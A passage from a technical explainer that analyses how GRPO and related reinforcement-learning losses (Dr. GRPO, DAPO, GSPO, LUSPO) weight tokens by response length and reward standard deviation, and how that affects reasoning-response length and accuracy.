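Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $L_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which is the same for every token in the response. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the current probability of the token at position $t$ with its probability when the policy sampled the response. The clip function and the minimum together clip this ratio. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled groups. The last term is the KL penalty, whose strength $\beta$ many recipes set to zero.

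To see how much each token counts, consider the first update after sampling. Every ratio is still 1, so clipping has no effect, and a small change in a ratio equals a small change in the logarithm of the token's probability. Without the KL penalty, the gradient for one group is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\frac{A_i}{G\,L_i}\,\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t})$$

where $\pi(o_{i,t})$ is the policy's probability for that token, given the question and the text so far. All responses in the group share the factor $G$, so tokens differ only in the weight $A_i/L_i$.

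Dividing the loss by response length gives each token less weight in a longer response. Training therefore reinforces each token of a correct answer (positive advantage) more strongly when the answer is short, and penalizes each token of a wrong answer (negative advantage) less when the answer is long.

### One group, worked through

Suppose a group has two correct answers, of 200 and 400 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 400 and 1,600 tokens. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The table leaves out the shared factor $G$.

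| Response | Weight per token, divided by length | Total weight, divided by length | Weight per token, undivided | Total weight, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | +0.005 | +1 | +1 | +200 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.0025 | +1 | +1 | +400 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.0025 | −1 | −1 | −400 |
| Wrong, 1,600 tokens | −0.000625 | −1 | −1 | −1,600 |

With the division, the update pushes down the probability of each token in the 1,600-token wrong answer only a quarter as hard as in the 400-token wrong answer. It pushes up the probability of each token in the 200-token correct answer twice as hard as in the 400-token correct answer. Over many updates, we expect correct answers to become shorter and the remaining wrong answers to become longer.

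Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that this reading accounts only for the denominator. A longer response also has more tokens in the sum, so its total weight stays the same. The table shows this, since both wrong answers total −1 after the division. When responses differ in length, no scheme can give equal weight to both responses and tokens. Dividing by length gives each response equal total weight, while omitting the division gives each token equal weight.

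This trade-off helps explain why practical advice conflicts. *What Broke & Why* attributes length inflation to averaging over all tokens, because this gives long responses more influence than short ones. It recommends averaging within each response first, the step that Liu and colleagues identify as the source of the bias. The guide also says that averaging over all tokens weakens the per-token penalty for a long wrong answer, but in the worked group only dividing by each response's length does that.

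Training aims to raise the expected reward, so a weighting is unbiased if, on average, it gives the gradient of the expected reward. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens. The gradient therefore contains one term per token, each multiplied by the response's full advantage and not divided by the response's length. Liu and colleagues derive this result and use it to justify dropping the division in Dr. GRPO. An unbiased weighting can still change response length if length and correctness are related.

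### Why divide at all?

Dividing by length does reduce noise. The gradient from a response is a sum over its tokens, and if each token contributes about the same amount of random variation, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In the example group, without the division, the gradient from the 1,600-token answer would have about eight times the variance of the gradient from the 200-token answer.

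*VL Norm* (2025) checked this by computing gradients for 128 responses and measuring how far each was from their average. The variance grew in proportion to length in the parts of the model's last layer that the paper examined. The paper suggests that this is why GRPO divides by response length, and why DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in all the responses.

For the worked group, DAPO's divisor would be 2,600, so every token would have a weight of +1/2,600 or −1/2,600. Long responses are then penalized as much per token as short ones, but they have more total influence. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes removing GRPO's normalization as a trade-off that reduces bias but makes gradients noisier.

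### How the division entered PPO code

PPO's objective sums the terms for all the tokens in a response without dividing by the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues examined the PPO code in five open-source projects: the training libraries TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and the replication projects SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided the loss by response length. This mismatch between formula and code existed before GRPO was published.

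They suspect that developers carried the habit over from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Pretraining code packs text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over a block divides every gradient by the same constant. This improves numerical stability without changing the relative weights. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the divisor varies too and the relative weights change.

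This finding also limits what the early replications can show. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO instead of GRPO, but their code also divided the loss by response length. Their responses grew longer too, but this is not independent evidence that reasoning alone drives the growth.

### Does the net pressure favour longer responses?

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLIFF* that GRPO has no inherent tendency to lengthen responses. Their argument starts from the fact that a model stops writing when it produces a special end token, so a response of $L$ tokens consists of $L-1$ ordinary tokens and one end token. Making the end token more likely favours stopping, while making an ordinary token more likely at a point where the model might have stopped favours continuing.

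They add up the advantages of all the ordinary tokens and subtract those of the end tokens. Each response contributes $A_i(L_i-1)-A_i$, or $A_i(L_i-2)$. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the −2 drops out and the net pressure is

$$\Phi=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_iL_i=G\,\sigma\,(\bar L_{\text{correct}}-\bar L_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and the last two terms are the average lengths of its correct and wrong responses. A positive $\Phi$ favours longer responses. Training therefore lengthens responses if the correct ones in the group are longer than the wrong ones, and shortens them if they are shorter. In the authors' words, GRPO is "a faithful amplifier" of a correlation that the model's samples already contain.

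However, the derivation does not apply to the original GRPO, which divides each response's loss by that response's length. Han and colleagues call their loss GRPO, but they divide by the total number of tokens in the group, as DAPO does, so every token in a group counts equally. The same reasoning would hold for Dr. GRPO, which also weights tokens equally.

The worked group shows how much this matters. The correct answers average 300 tokens and the wrong ones 1,000, so without division by response length,

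$$\Phi=200+400-400-1{,}600=-1{,}400$$

and the pressure is to shorten. With the division, each length cancels and the sum becomes $1+1-1-1=0$. The end tokens no longer cancel exactly, but they change the result by less than 0.01. By this count, division by length removes nearly all the pressure to shorten and adds no pressure to lengthen. In a group where the correct answers were longer, it would remove the pressure to lengthen instead.

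Wrong answers are usually longer, at least in finished models. Fatemi and colleagues found that wrong answers were longer on average for all four models they tested, on all three benchmarks. For Phi-4 on MATH-500, correct answers averaged 529 tokens and wrong ones 1,107. These averages combine easy and hard questions, whereas $\Phi$ compares answers to the same question. However, *Re²* found that wrong responses were also longer among responses to a single problem. An undivided loss should therefore tend to shorten responses, and GRPO could produce longer responses than Dr. GRPO without adding any pressure to lengthen them.

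This account does not explain why responses grow, because a loss that favors neither longer nor shorter responses would not lengthen them from 500 tokens to several thousand. Han and colleagues also saw responses lengthen in their own runs, including those with ordinary rewards. Their formula implies that correct responses in those groups were, on balance, longer than wrong ones, but they plot only the average length of all responses, which is not enough to confirm this.

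Cliff uses a stronger model to find the first mistake in each wrong response, and it can give extra credit to the tokens before the mistake. Their analysis implies that more extra credit creates more pressure to lengthen responses, and varying the credit partly tests this. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 1,506 tokens and 65.7% accuracy without extra credit, 1,481 tokens and 64.7% with half the credit a correct response receives, and 1,959 tokens and 64.0% with full credit. Only full credit lengthened responses, so the prediction holds only roughly. Still, the runs show that how training assigns credit to tokens can lengthen responses considerably without improving accuracy.

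### A different way to count

Han and colleagues' sum counts every ordinary token as a decision not to stop. But a model in the middle of an equation has almost no chance of stopping, so making its next token less likely mostly makes other ordinary tokens more likely. A response's length may depend more on a few choices, such as which method to try or whether to check the result.

We can instead ask how an update changes the odds of whole responses. Giving every token in a response the weight $A_i/L_i$ is the same as giving that weight to the log-probability of the whole response. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write each of the four responses and can adjust their probabilities independently. The change in average length is then proportional to

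$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_i\,(L_i-\bar L)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight and $\bar L$ is the group's average length. To put both versions on a similar scale, the undivided version in the table uses $w_i=A_i/\bar L$, with the same divisor for every response.

| Correct lengths | Wrong lengths | Change, divided by own length | Change, same divisor for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 400 | 400 and 1,600 | −0.71 | −0.54 |
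| 400 and 400 | 400 and 1,600 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 400 and 400 | 100 and 1,600 | +0.88 | −0.36 |

In the original group, dividing by length makes the pressure to shorten slightly stronger. It weakens the penalty on the 1,600-token wrong answer but strengthens the reward for the 200-token correct one. If the correct answer had 400 tokens instead, dividing by length would weaken the pressure.

In the last group, the division reverses the direction of the length change. The wrong answers are still longer on average, but one has only 100 tokens, and dividing by such a small number makes its penalty very large. The policy moves away from very short responses, so its average length rises. The division can therefore push toward longer responses, particularly when some wrong answers are very short. An untrained base model that sometimes gives up or guesses early might produce many groups like this.

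This calculation also simplifies the problem, because a real model cannot adjust each response independently. When it learns to avoid one short guess, it may become less likely to make similar guesses on other questions. Still, the calculation shows that knowing which answers are longer on average is not enough to predict the effect of the division.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes the same two opposing effects. Correct responses train the policy to favour brevity, and wrong ones train it to avoid very short responses, so the paper predicts that responses will lengthen when accuracy is low and shorten when it is high. It adds that the bias has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance within each step.

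The advantages sum to zero, even on hard questions. If one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones has an advantage of −0.38. Their effects on length can still be unbalanced, as the last row of the table shows.

The balance can also fail in GSPO, which clips whole responses. The same paper reports that correct responses dominate the gradient in GSPO and that the model's responses tend to get shorter and shorter. Dividing by length can therefore contribute to either longer or shorter responses, depending on which responses influence the gradient most.

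### Wrong answers that grow longer

Response lengths measured in GRPO runs are consistent with weaker penalties on long wrong answers, but they do not isolate the cause. *R²PO* (2026) measured lengths on the first 100 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, before training and after 100 steps of GRPO. Correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. The paper attributes such growth to the policy using extra tokens to reduce the penalty.

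The 14-token difference could also come from a change in which problems the model gets wrong. If the model learns to solve the easier problems, its remaining failures are on harder ones, which tend to need longer answers. Comparing only the problems the model fails both before and after training would avoid this, though a set of 100 problems may contain too few of them.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tracked the difference in length between correct and wrong responses throughout training. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO's averaging, wrong responses were much longer than correct ones relative to the average length, as Liu and colleagues would expect. But wrong answers also tend to be longer in models that have finished training, so the gap alone does not show that the loss caused it.

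### Do negative advantages favour longer responses?

Fatemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Liu and colleagues by a separate argument. They claim that wrong answers push the model toward longer responses and correct answers toward shorter ones, and that accuracy sometimes improves because a model that keeps writing happens to reach the right answer. In their account, the increase in length comes before the gain in accuracy and is a side effect of minimizing the loss.

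Their argument for PPO concerns generalized advantage estimation, the usual way of assigning credit to individual tokens. PPO's second network estimates the expected reward after each token. A token's advantage is the sum of the changes in this estimate from that token onwards, with each later change multiplied by another factor of $\lambda$, typically 0.95. The reward arrives only at the end, so most of the credit or blame falls on the last few dozen tokens. For a long response of $L$ tokens, Fatemi and colleagues show that

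$$\text{average loss}\ \propto\ -\frac{R}{L(1-\lambda)}+O\!\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

$R$ is the final reward minus the network's estimate just before it, and $\delta$ is the largest change in the estimate between neighbouring earlier tokens. If a wrong response has $R=-0.5$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the main term is 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.005 for 2,000, so a longer wrong response has a smaller loss. For a correct response, $R$ is positive and the loss is negative, so a shorter response has the lower loss.

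The result assumes that the final surprise $R$ has the same sign as the reward, which Fatemi and colleagues support with an argument about how the value estimates lag behind during training. It also assumes that the estimates change very little from token to token. The main term shrinks as the response gets longer but the bound on the error does not, so the main term is sure to dominate only if $\delta$ is well below $|R|/L$. For a response of 10,000 tokens with $R=-0.5$, that means changes well below 0.00005 per token. This is a worst case, and errors in opposite directions may partly cancel.

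The theorem also assumes that PPO averages the loss over the response. Before averaging, the advantages sum to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, whatever the length. The $L$ in the main term therefore comes entirely from the division that Liu and colleagues found in PPO code. Fatemi and colleagues criticize Liu and colleagues' explanation, but their own result for PPO relies on the same division.

A smaller loss also does not by itself make the model write more, because the optimizer changes token probabilities and cannot lengthen a response the model has already sampled. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with PPO on four problems it never solved, its loss fell as its responses grew. They take this as direct evidence that minimizing the loss makes responses longer, but the formula divides by length, so the loss would fall whatever made the responses grow.

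### The decision to stop

Their argument for GRPO avoids this problem because it is about the end token itself. If a response has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of each of its tokens, including the end token, reduces the loss, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. A positive advantage has the opposite effect.

The proof holds every earlier token fixed and changes only the probability of the last one. It also assumes that this probability was neither very small nor very large before the update, and the effect ends once clipping applies. The effect would remain without division by length, which only makes it smaller. In the example group, the end token of the 1,600-token answer has a weight of −0.000625 with the division and −1 without it.

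Holding the earlier tokens fixed is also the main difference from Han and colleagues' derivation. The 1,600-token answer has 1,599 ordinary tokens and one end token. Penalising the end token favours continuing, while penalising the ordinary tokens favours stopping wherever stopping was a real option. Fatemi and colleagues count only the end token, while Han and colleagues count all the tokens equally. The actual effect is probably somewhere between the two, because stopping is a real option at only some positions, such as just after the model has stated an answer.

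The end tokens of correct and wrong responses also occur in different contexts. Training teaches the model to stop after a correct answer and continue after a wrong one. If the model can partly tell these situations apart, it may learn to continue when an answer looks doubtful. That would lengthen some responses and could improve accuracy, so negative advantages don't necessarily produce useless text.

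Both arguments apply only when the response ends on its own. A truncated response has no end token, so its negative advantage penalizes only ordinary tokens, and Han and colleagues note that this limits growth in length. The effect is also absent when every response in a GRPO group is wrong, because the advantages are all zero. PPO can still penalize such responses, which may be why it lengthened responses to problems that the model never solved, while GRPO with a KL penalty produced very short ones.

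Fatemi and colleagues prove a result much like Liu and colleagues' claim about short answers. They compare two correct responses that differ from the first token, have the same positive advantage and have not reached the clipping limit. If the two first tokens are also about equally likely, the update usually reinforces the shorter response more, again because the loss is divided by length. In the worked group, this division gives each token of the 200-token correct answer twice the weight of each token in the 400-token one. The proof also includes a factor for how the network's parameters affect its outputs, but Fatemi and colleagues consider this factor minor on the basis of their experiments.

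Training on only correct or only wrong responses makes these pressures easier to separate. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They computed advantages from the full group as usual, then discarded either the correct or the wrong responses before each update. They mainly wanted to know what a model learns from each kind, but they also tested the models with responses capped at 8,192 tokens instead of the usual 32,768. A model that writes longer responses should lose more accuracy under the lower cap.

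On AIME 2024, the cap lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for the model trained on wrong responses and 3.8 points for the model trained on correct ones. Without the length bias in the loss, the drops were 4.9 and 3.7 points. On AMC 2023, they were 4.8 and 2.4 points with the bias, and 4.2 and 2.6 without it. Most of the gap between the two models remained after the correction, which suggests that training on wrong answers favours longer responses even without division by length, as expected from the end-token argument. The evidence is indirect, because a model can also lose accuracy under a cap if the problems it solves happen to need longer solutions.

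## What does Dr. GRPO change, and does the change hold up in experiments?

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", drops GRPO's divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In experiments, dropping each division helped in some settings but not in others. In one algorithm, removing the division by length made responses longer.

### Deriving the correction

Liu and colleagues justify the correction with the gradient of the expected reward, which has one term for each token and no division by length. For a response of $L$ tokens sampled from the policy $\pi$, with reward $R$, it is

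$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\left[R\sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla\log\pi(o_t)\right]$$

where $o_t$ is the token at position $t$. Estimates of this gradient from a few samples are noisy, and subtracting a baseline $B$ from the reward makes them less so. The baseline does not change the expected gradient as long as it does not depend on the sampled token, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1:

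$$\mathbb{E}[B\,\nabla\log\pi(o_t)]=B\sum_{o_t}\nabla\pi(o_t)=B\,\nabla 1=0$$

GRPO uses the group's average reward $\bar R$ as its baseline. This average includes the response's own reward, so it is not quite independent of the response. But if $b_i$ is the average reward of the other $G-1$ responses, then

$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

and $b_i$ does meet the condition. Using the group average therefore only shrinks every gradient by the same factor, which is 15/16 in a group of 16. The learning rate can absorb that. The estimate for one group becomes

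$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t})$$

This formula does not divide by $L_i$ or by the standard deviation. Length varies between responses and the standard deviation varies between groups, so no learning rate could make up for either division. Dr. GRPO therefore uses $R_i-\bar R$ as the advantage, gives every token of the response that full advantage, and keeps PPO's clipping. (One formula in the paper's appendix still includes the standard deviation, although the argument there removes it.)

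The derivation is exact only for the first update after sampling. Later updates on the same responses use clipping, which introduces its own bias.

### The change in code

Many training programs calculate the loss with a function called `masked_mean`, which adds up the losses of a response's tokens and divides by the number of tokens in that response, `mask.sum(axis=dim)`. Liu and colleagues replace this divisor with a constant, `MAX_TOKENS`, the most tokens the model may generate. With a limit of 3,000, the program divides the summed loss by 3,000 whether the answer has 200 tokens or 1,600.

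Other constants work too and change only the size of the gradient. The divisor must stay the same throughout training, even in recipes that raise the token limit partway through. If the divisor rose with the limit, doubling the limit would halve the gradients. The other change is to remove the division by the standard deviation from the advantage calculation.

### The test on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO on questions from the MATH training set. They used DeepSeek-R1's prompt template, gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and left out the KL penalty. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

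Length and reward first rose together under both algorithms, but only GRPO's responses kept getting longer after reward growth slowed. The two models had similar accuracy on the benchmarks, though the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter. The team saw the same difference in length when it trained a Llama model.

The late growth in response length under GRPO therefore depended on at least one of the two divisions, and it improved accuracy little or not at all. The divisions cannot explain all the growth, because responses also lengthened without them. Some of the early growth may have been useful reasoning, and some may have come from the model learning to handle its prompt template, since that template lowered the average accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 33.1% to 7.9% before any training. The experiment did not hold length fixed, so it cannot show whether the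 early growth caused the early accuracy gains.

The experiment also removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation at the same time. The paper attributes the shorter wrong answers to removing the division by length, but removing the other division may also have contributed.

The paper's best-known result is weaker evidence for the correction. The team used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight A100 processors, producing Oat-Zero-7B, which scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. It averaged 51.4% over the five benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for another team's model, PRIME-Zero-7B. That lead comes entirely from eight AIME problems, and PRIME-Zero-7B averaged 2.4 points higher on the other four benchmarks. The two training recipes differed in more than the loss, so neither result is much evidence for or against Dr. GRPO itself.

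Mu and colleagues made a closer comparison using their models trained on only correct or only wrong responses. Across two benchmarks and two token limits, seven of the eight scores were 0.3 to 1.8 points lower with the length correction, and the eighth was 0.1 points higher. The team found that repeating the whole evaluation of a similar model could shift its AIME average by about 0.8 points, and different training seeds would add more variation. The correction made little difference to accuracy here, which fits Liu and colleagues' claim that it saves tokens without affecting performance.

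### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Dividing by the standard deviation scales every advantage within a question by the same factor, so it can't favour a long response over a short one. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that it changes how much each question counts relative to the others.

Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct and the rewards are 1 and 0. Each correct response has an advantage of $(G-k)/G$ before the division, and each wrong one has $-k/G$. Let $\Delta$ be the average gradient of the correct responses' log-probabilities minus the average for the wrong ones. Adding up the responses and dividing by $G$ gives an update of

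$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,\Delta=\sigma^2\Delta,\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is the Dr. GRPO update. GRPO divides it by $\sigma$, which leaves $\sigma\Delta$. DAPO also divides by $\sigma$, but it discards the groups in which $\sigma$ is zero and samples others to replace them.

With eight responses, $\sigma$ is 0.5 if four are correct and about 0.33 if only one is. For the same $\Delta$, the update for a question with one correct response is 66% as large as for a question with four under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy questions than Dr. GRPO does. In the limit of large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate $p$, while GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which increases fastest when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

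Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this shift on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. Problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 13.9% of the total gradient under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO, again in the limit of large groups. In their simulation with groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, with 14.3% under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO, and about 44% of the problems would give no update.

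GRPO's extra weight on hard problems may be useful. In the simulation, which used 6,000 one-parameter policies in place of a language model, the hardest quarter of problems reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Since $\sigma$ is never above 0.5, Dr. GRPO's updates are at most half as large as GRPO's. If both runs used the same learning rate, slower training overall could explain part of the gap. The simulated policies wrote no text, so the simulation gives no direct evidence about length.

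Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of a question's update. This can affect response length indirectly, if the questions that gain weight are ones whose updates push the model toward longer responses. Dividing by response length changes $\Delta$ itself, because it reduces the influence of long responses within each average.

### Longer responses in Countdown

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on its own. They trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 4, 3, 2 and 2, it could reach 16 by writing 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 0.1, and a correct expression earned another 0.9. Their main runs left out the division, as Liu and colleagues recommend, and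 they then restored it for comparison.

With the division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses grew faster and stayed longer. The reward rose to 0.1 at the same pace in every run over the first 25 steps, so the longer responses did not help the model learn the format. The reward then stalled in the run with the division.

To find the cause, the team trained two more models with the division in place, one with only the positive advantages and the other with only the negative ones. Length in the positive-only run followed the run without the division, while length in the negative-only run followed the run with it. The negative advantages therefore caused the early growth in length.

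These penalties were so strong because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which was small. A weak model rarely solves a puzzle at first, so almost every reward is 0 or 0.1. Suppose one response in a group of four earns 0.1 and the others earn 0. Before the division, its advantage is +0.075 and each of the others has −0.025. Dividing by the sample standard deviation of 0.05 makes these 20 times as large, at +1.5 and −0.5. Each penalty lowers the probability of every token in a badly formatted response, including the end token. Once the end token became unlikely enough, the model tended to keep writing after giving its answer.

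Text after the answer cannot help the model find that answer, so this growth was length inflation. It also directly supports Fatemi and colleagues' argument that penalizing the end token makes responses longer.

The division also reduces how much a correct solution counts relative to correct formatting. If one response in four solves the puzzle and the other three earn only the format reward, the advantages are +0.675 and −0.225, nine times those in the group where one response only got the format right. After division, both groups have advantages of +1.5 and −0.5, so learning to solve the puzzle counts no more than learning to format an answer. This may be why the reward stalled. A run that multiplied every advantage by a constant 20 would show how much of the effect came from this change in relative weight and how much from larger updates.

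The division's effect on final accuracy depended on the model's size. It lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 85% to 60%, but the 3-billion-parameter model scored 86% with it and 84% without it. Park and colleagues conclude that the division generally hurts performance, but the larger model's results don't support that, and the team used few seeds and discarded unstable runs. The smaller model's large drop may also depend on the format reward, because an ordinary reward of 1 or 0 would create no separate format groups for the division to amplify.

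*Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba, suggests that question difficulty matters too. The team trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems. Removing the division made training more stable and effective when the rewards in a group were nearly all the same, as they often are on easy problems.

The Alibaba team then recommended subtracting the group's average reward but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Every question in the batch then has the same divisor, which keeps the scale of the advantages steady without giving extra weight to questions on which nearly all the responses agree.

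### Other ways to average the loss

Dr. GRPO is one of several methods that change how the loss averages over tokens. In the table, $\ell_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for one token, as in the GRPO objective, and $M$ is Dr. GRPO's constant divisor. GSPO and LUSPO use one clipped term $c_i$ per response. The last column gives the weight of each token's gradient at the first update after sampling, when clipping has no effect.

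| Method | Objective for one group | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | $\frac{A_i}{G\,L_i}$ |
| Dr. GRPO | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{1}{M}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | $\frac{R_i-\bar R}{G\,M}$ |
| DAPO | $\frac{1}{\sum_j L_j}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | $\frac{A_i}{\sum_j L_j}$ |
| GSPO | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i c_i$ | $\frac{A_i}{G\,L_i}$ |
| LUSPO | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i L_i\,c_i$ | $\frac{A_i}{G}$ |

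Dr. GRPO, DAPO and LUSPO all give equal weight to tokens in long and short responses to the same question with the same reward. DAPO's divisor still depends on the sampled lengths, so each token counts for less when the responses are long overall. *VL Norm* shows that this also makes DAPO's gradient biased. It proposes unbiased weights with the least variance, which also avoid the extra noise that comes with a constant divisor.

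In the last section's worked example, the wrong answers contain 2,000 of the 2,600 tokens, so weighting tokens equally gives them 77% of the total weight, compared with half under GRPO. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) analyses the trade-off between weighting tokens equally and weighting responses equally, and concludes that neither is fully satisfactory.

Giving more weight to wrong responses isn't necessarily harmful. When Mu and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model only on wrong responses, it scored 35.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 36.4% when they trained it on both right and wrong ones. The same imbalance could do more harm to a base model that still gets most questions wrong.

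Direct comparisons of accuracy give conflicting results. In the Alibaba study, DAPO's average worked better than averaging within each response for base models, but made little difference for aligned models, which had already been trained further to answer questions well. The aligned models gained only about 2% from reinforcement learning, so the choice of loss could have little effect. The team also combined DAPO's average with its own way of normalizing advantages and an otherwise plain PPO loss, and this combination outperformed both GRPO and the full DAPO method.

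*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) mostly found the opposite when it compared the two averages at two learning rates on a multi-turn interaction task.

| Model | Learning rate | Average within each response | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00001 | 16.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00003 | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00001 | 20.2% | 21.1% |
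| Qwen3-4B | 0.00003 | 24.4% | 21.5% |

Averaging within each response scored higher in three of the four comparisons. For the larger model, the better choice depended on the learning rate, and tripling that rate changed the per-response version's score by 4.2 points. In a comparison at a single learning rate, a loss could therefore score poorly only because that rate didn't suit it. The task also differs from competition mathematics, where one response contains the whole solution.

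Open recipes differ. Park and colleagues leave out the standard deviation, the Alibaba team recommends averaging over all tokens, and *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* keeps GRPO's average within each response. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to check which average their training library uses by default. The choice is a single line in most code, so two runs that both use "GRPO" may have different loss functions.

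### When the same correction makes responses longer

GSPO compares the new and old probabilities of a whole response. Its ratio is

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi(o_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i)}\right)^{1/L_i}$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The clipped term $c_i$ in the table is the smaller of $s_iA_i$ and the same product with $s_i$ held inside the clipping band. The exponent $1/L_i$ brings the division by length back into the gradient, which is why GSPO and GRPO have the same token weights at the first update.

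GRPO and GSPO differ once clipping begins. GSPO's clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones, so *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes the length bias as minor in GRPO but marked in GSPO. In its experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that also takes images as input, GRPO lengthened responses and GSPO shortened them, with all other settings the same.

LUSPO, the paper's proposed correction, multiplies each response's term by its length. This cancels the division by length but keeps GSPO's clipping and the standard deviation, so comparing LUSPO with GSPO isolates the effect of that division more cleanly than comparing Dr. GRPO with GRPO does. The paper trained two text models, Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, on DAPO-MATH-17K with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The second is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for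 each token.

| Model and measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, average response | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, AIME 2024 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, MATH-500 | 71.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, average response | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 59.2% | 76.3% |

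Removing the division by length made responses at least 50% longer, whereas Dr. GRPO's changes kept them from growing. This fits the earlier point that the division can make responses longer or shorter, depending on which responses dominate the gradient. Correct responses dominate in GSPO, so removing the division reduces the pressure toward short responses.

LUSPO's benefit was smaller on images. Over six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct averaged 45.6% with LUSPO, 44.0% with GRPO and 43.6% with GSPO. One benchmark, LogicVista, accounts for 1.2 of LUSPO's 1.6-point lead over GRPO, and LUSPO scored lower than GRPO on two others. The paper did not compare LUSPO with GRPO on the text models, so the larger gains there may partly reflect a weakness of GSPO.

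LUSPO's advantage over GSPO does not come only from preventing a collapse in length. When mathematics problems were added to the image training data, GSPO's responses no longer collapsed, yet LUSPO still averaged 45.9% against GSPO's 43.6%. LUSPO's responses were also longer throughout that run.

The paper attributes the gains to length, arguing that longer responses let the model explore more and solve harder problems. But LUSPO also makes the model learn more from each long response during training, which could improve the policy even if the extra tokens at test time didn't help. Training with LUSPO's loss while keeping responses the same length as GSPO's would separate these explanations.

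## Does accuracy follow when length is changed by other means?

Accuracy rises with length only up to a point. When researchers still check answers for correctness but train a model towards different lengths, accuracy is often highest at a moderate length. Models that already write thousands of tokens can often drop a quarter of them without losing accuracy, but one base model improved while its responses more than doubled in length. Making a model write more after training raises accuracy in some cases and lowers it in others.

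### One model trained to many lengths

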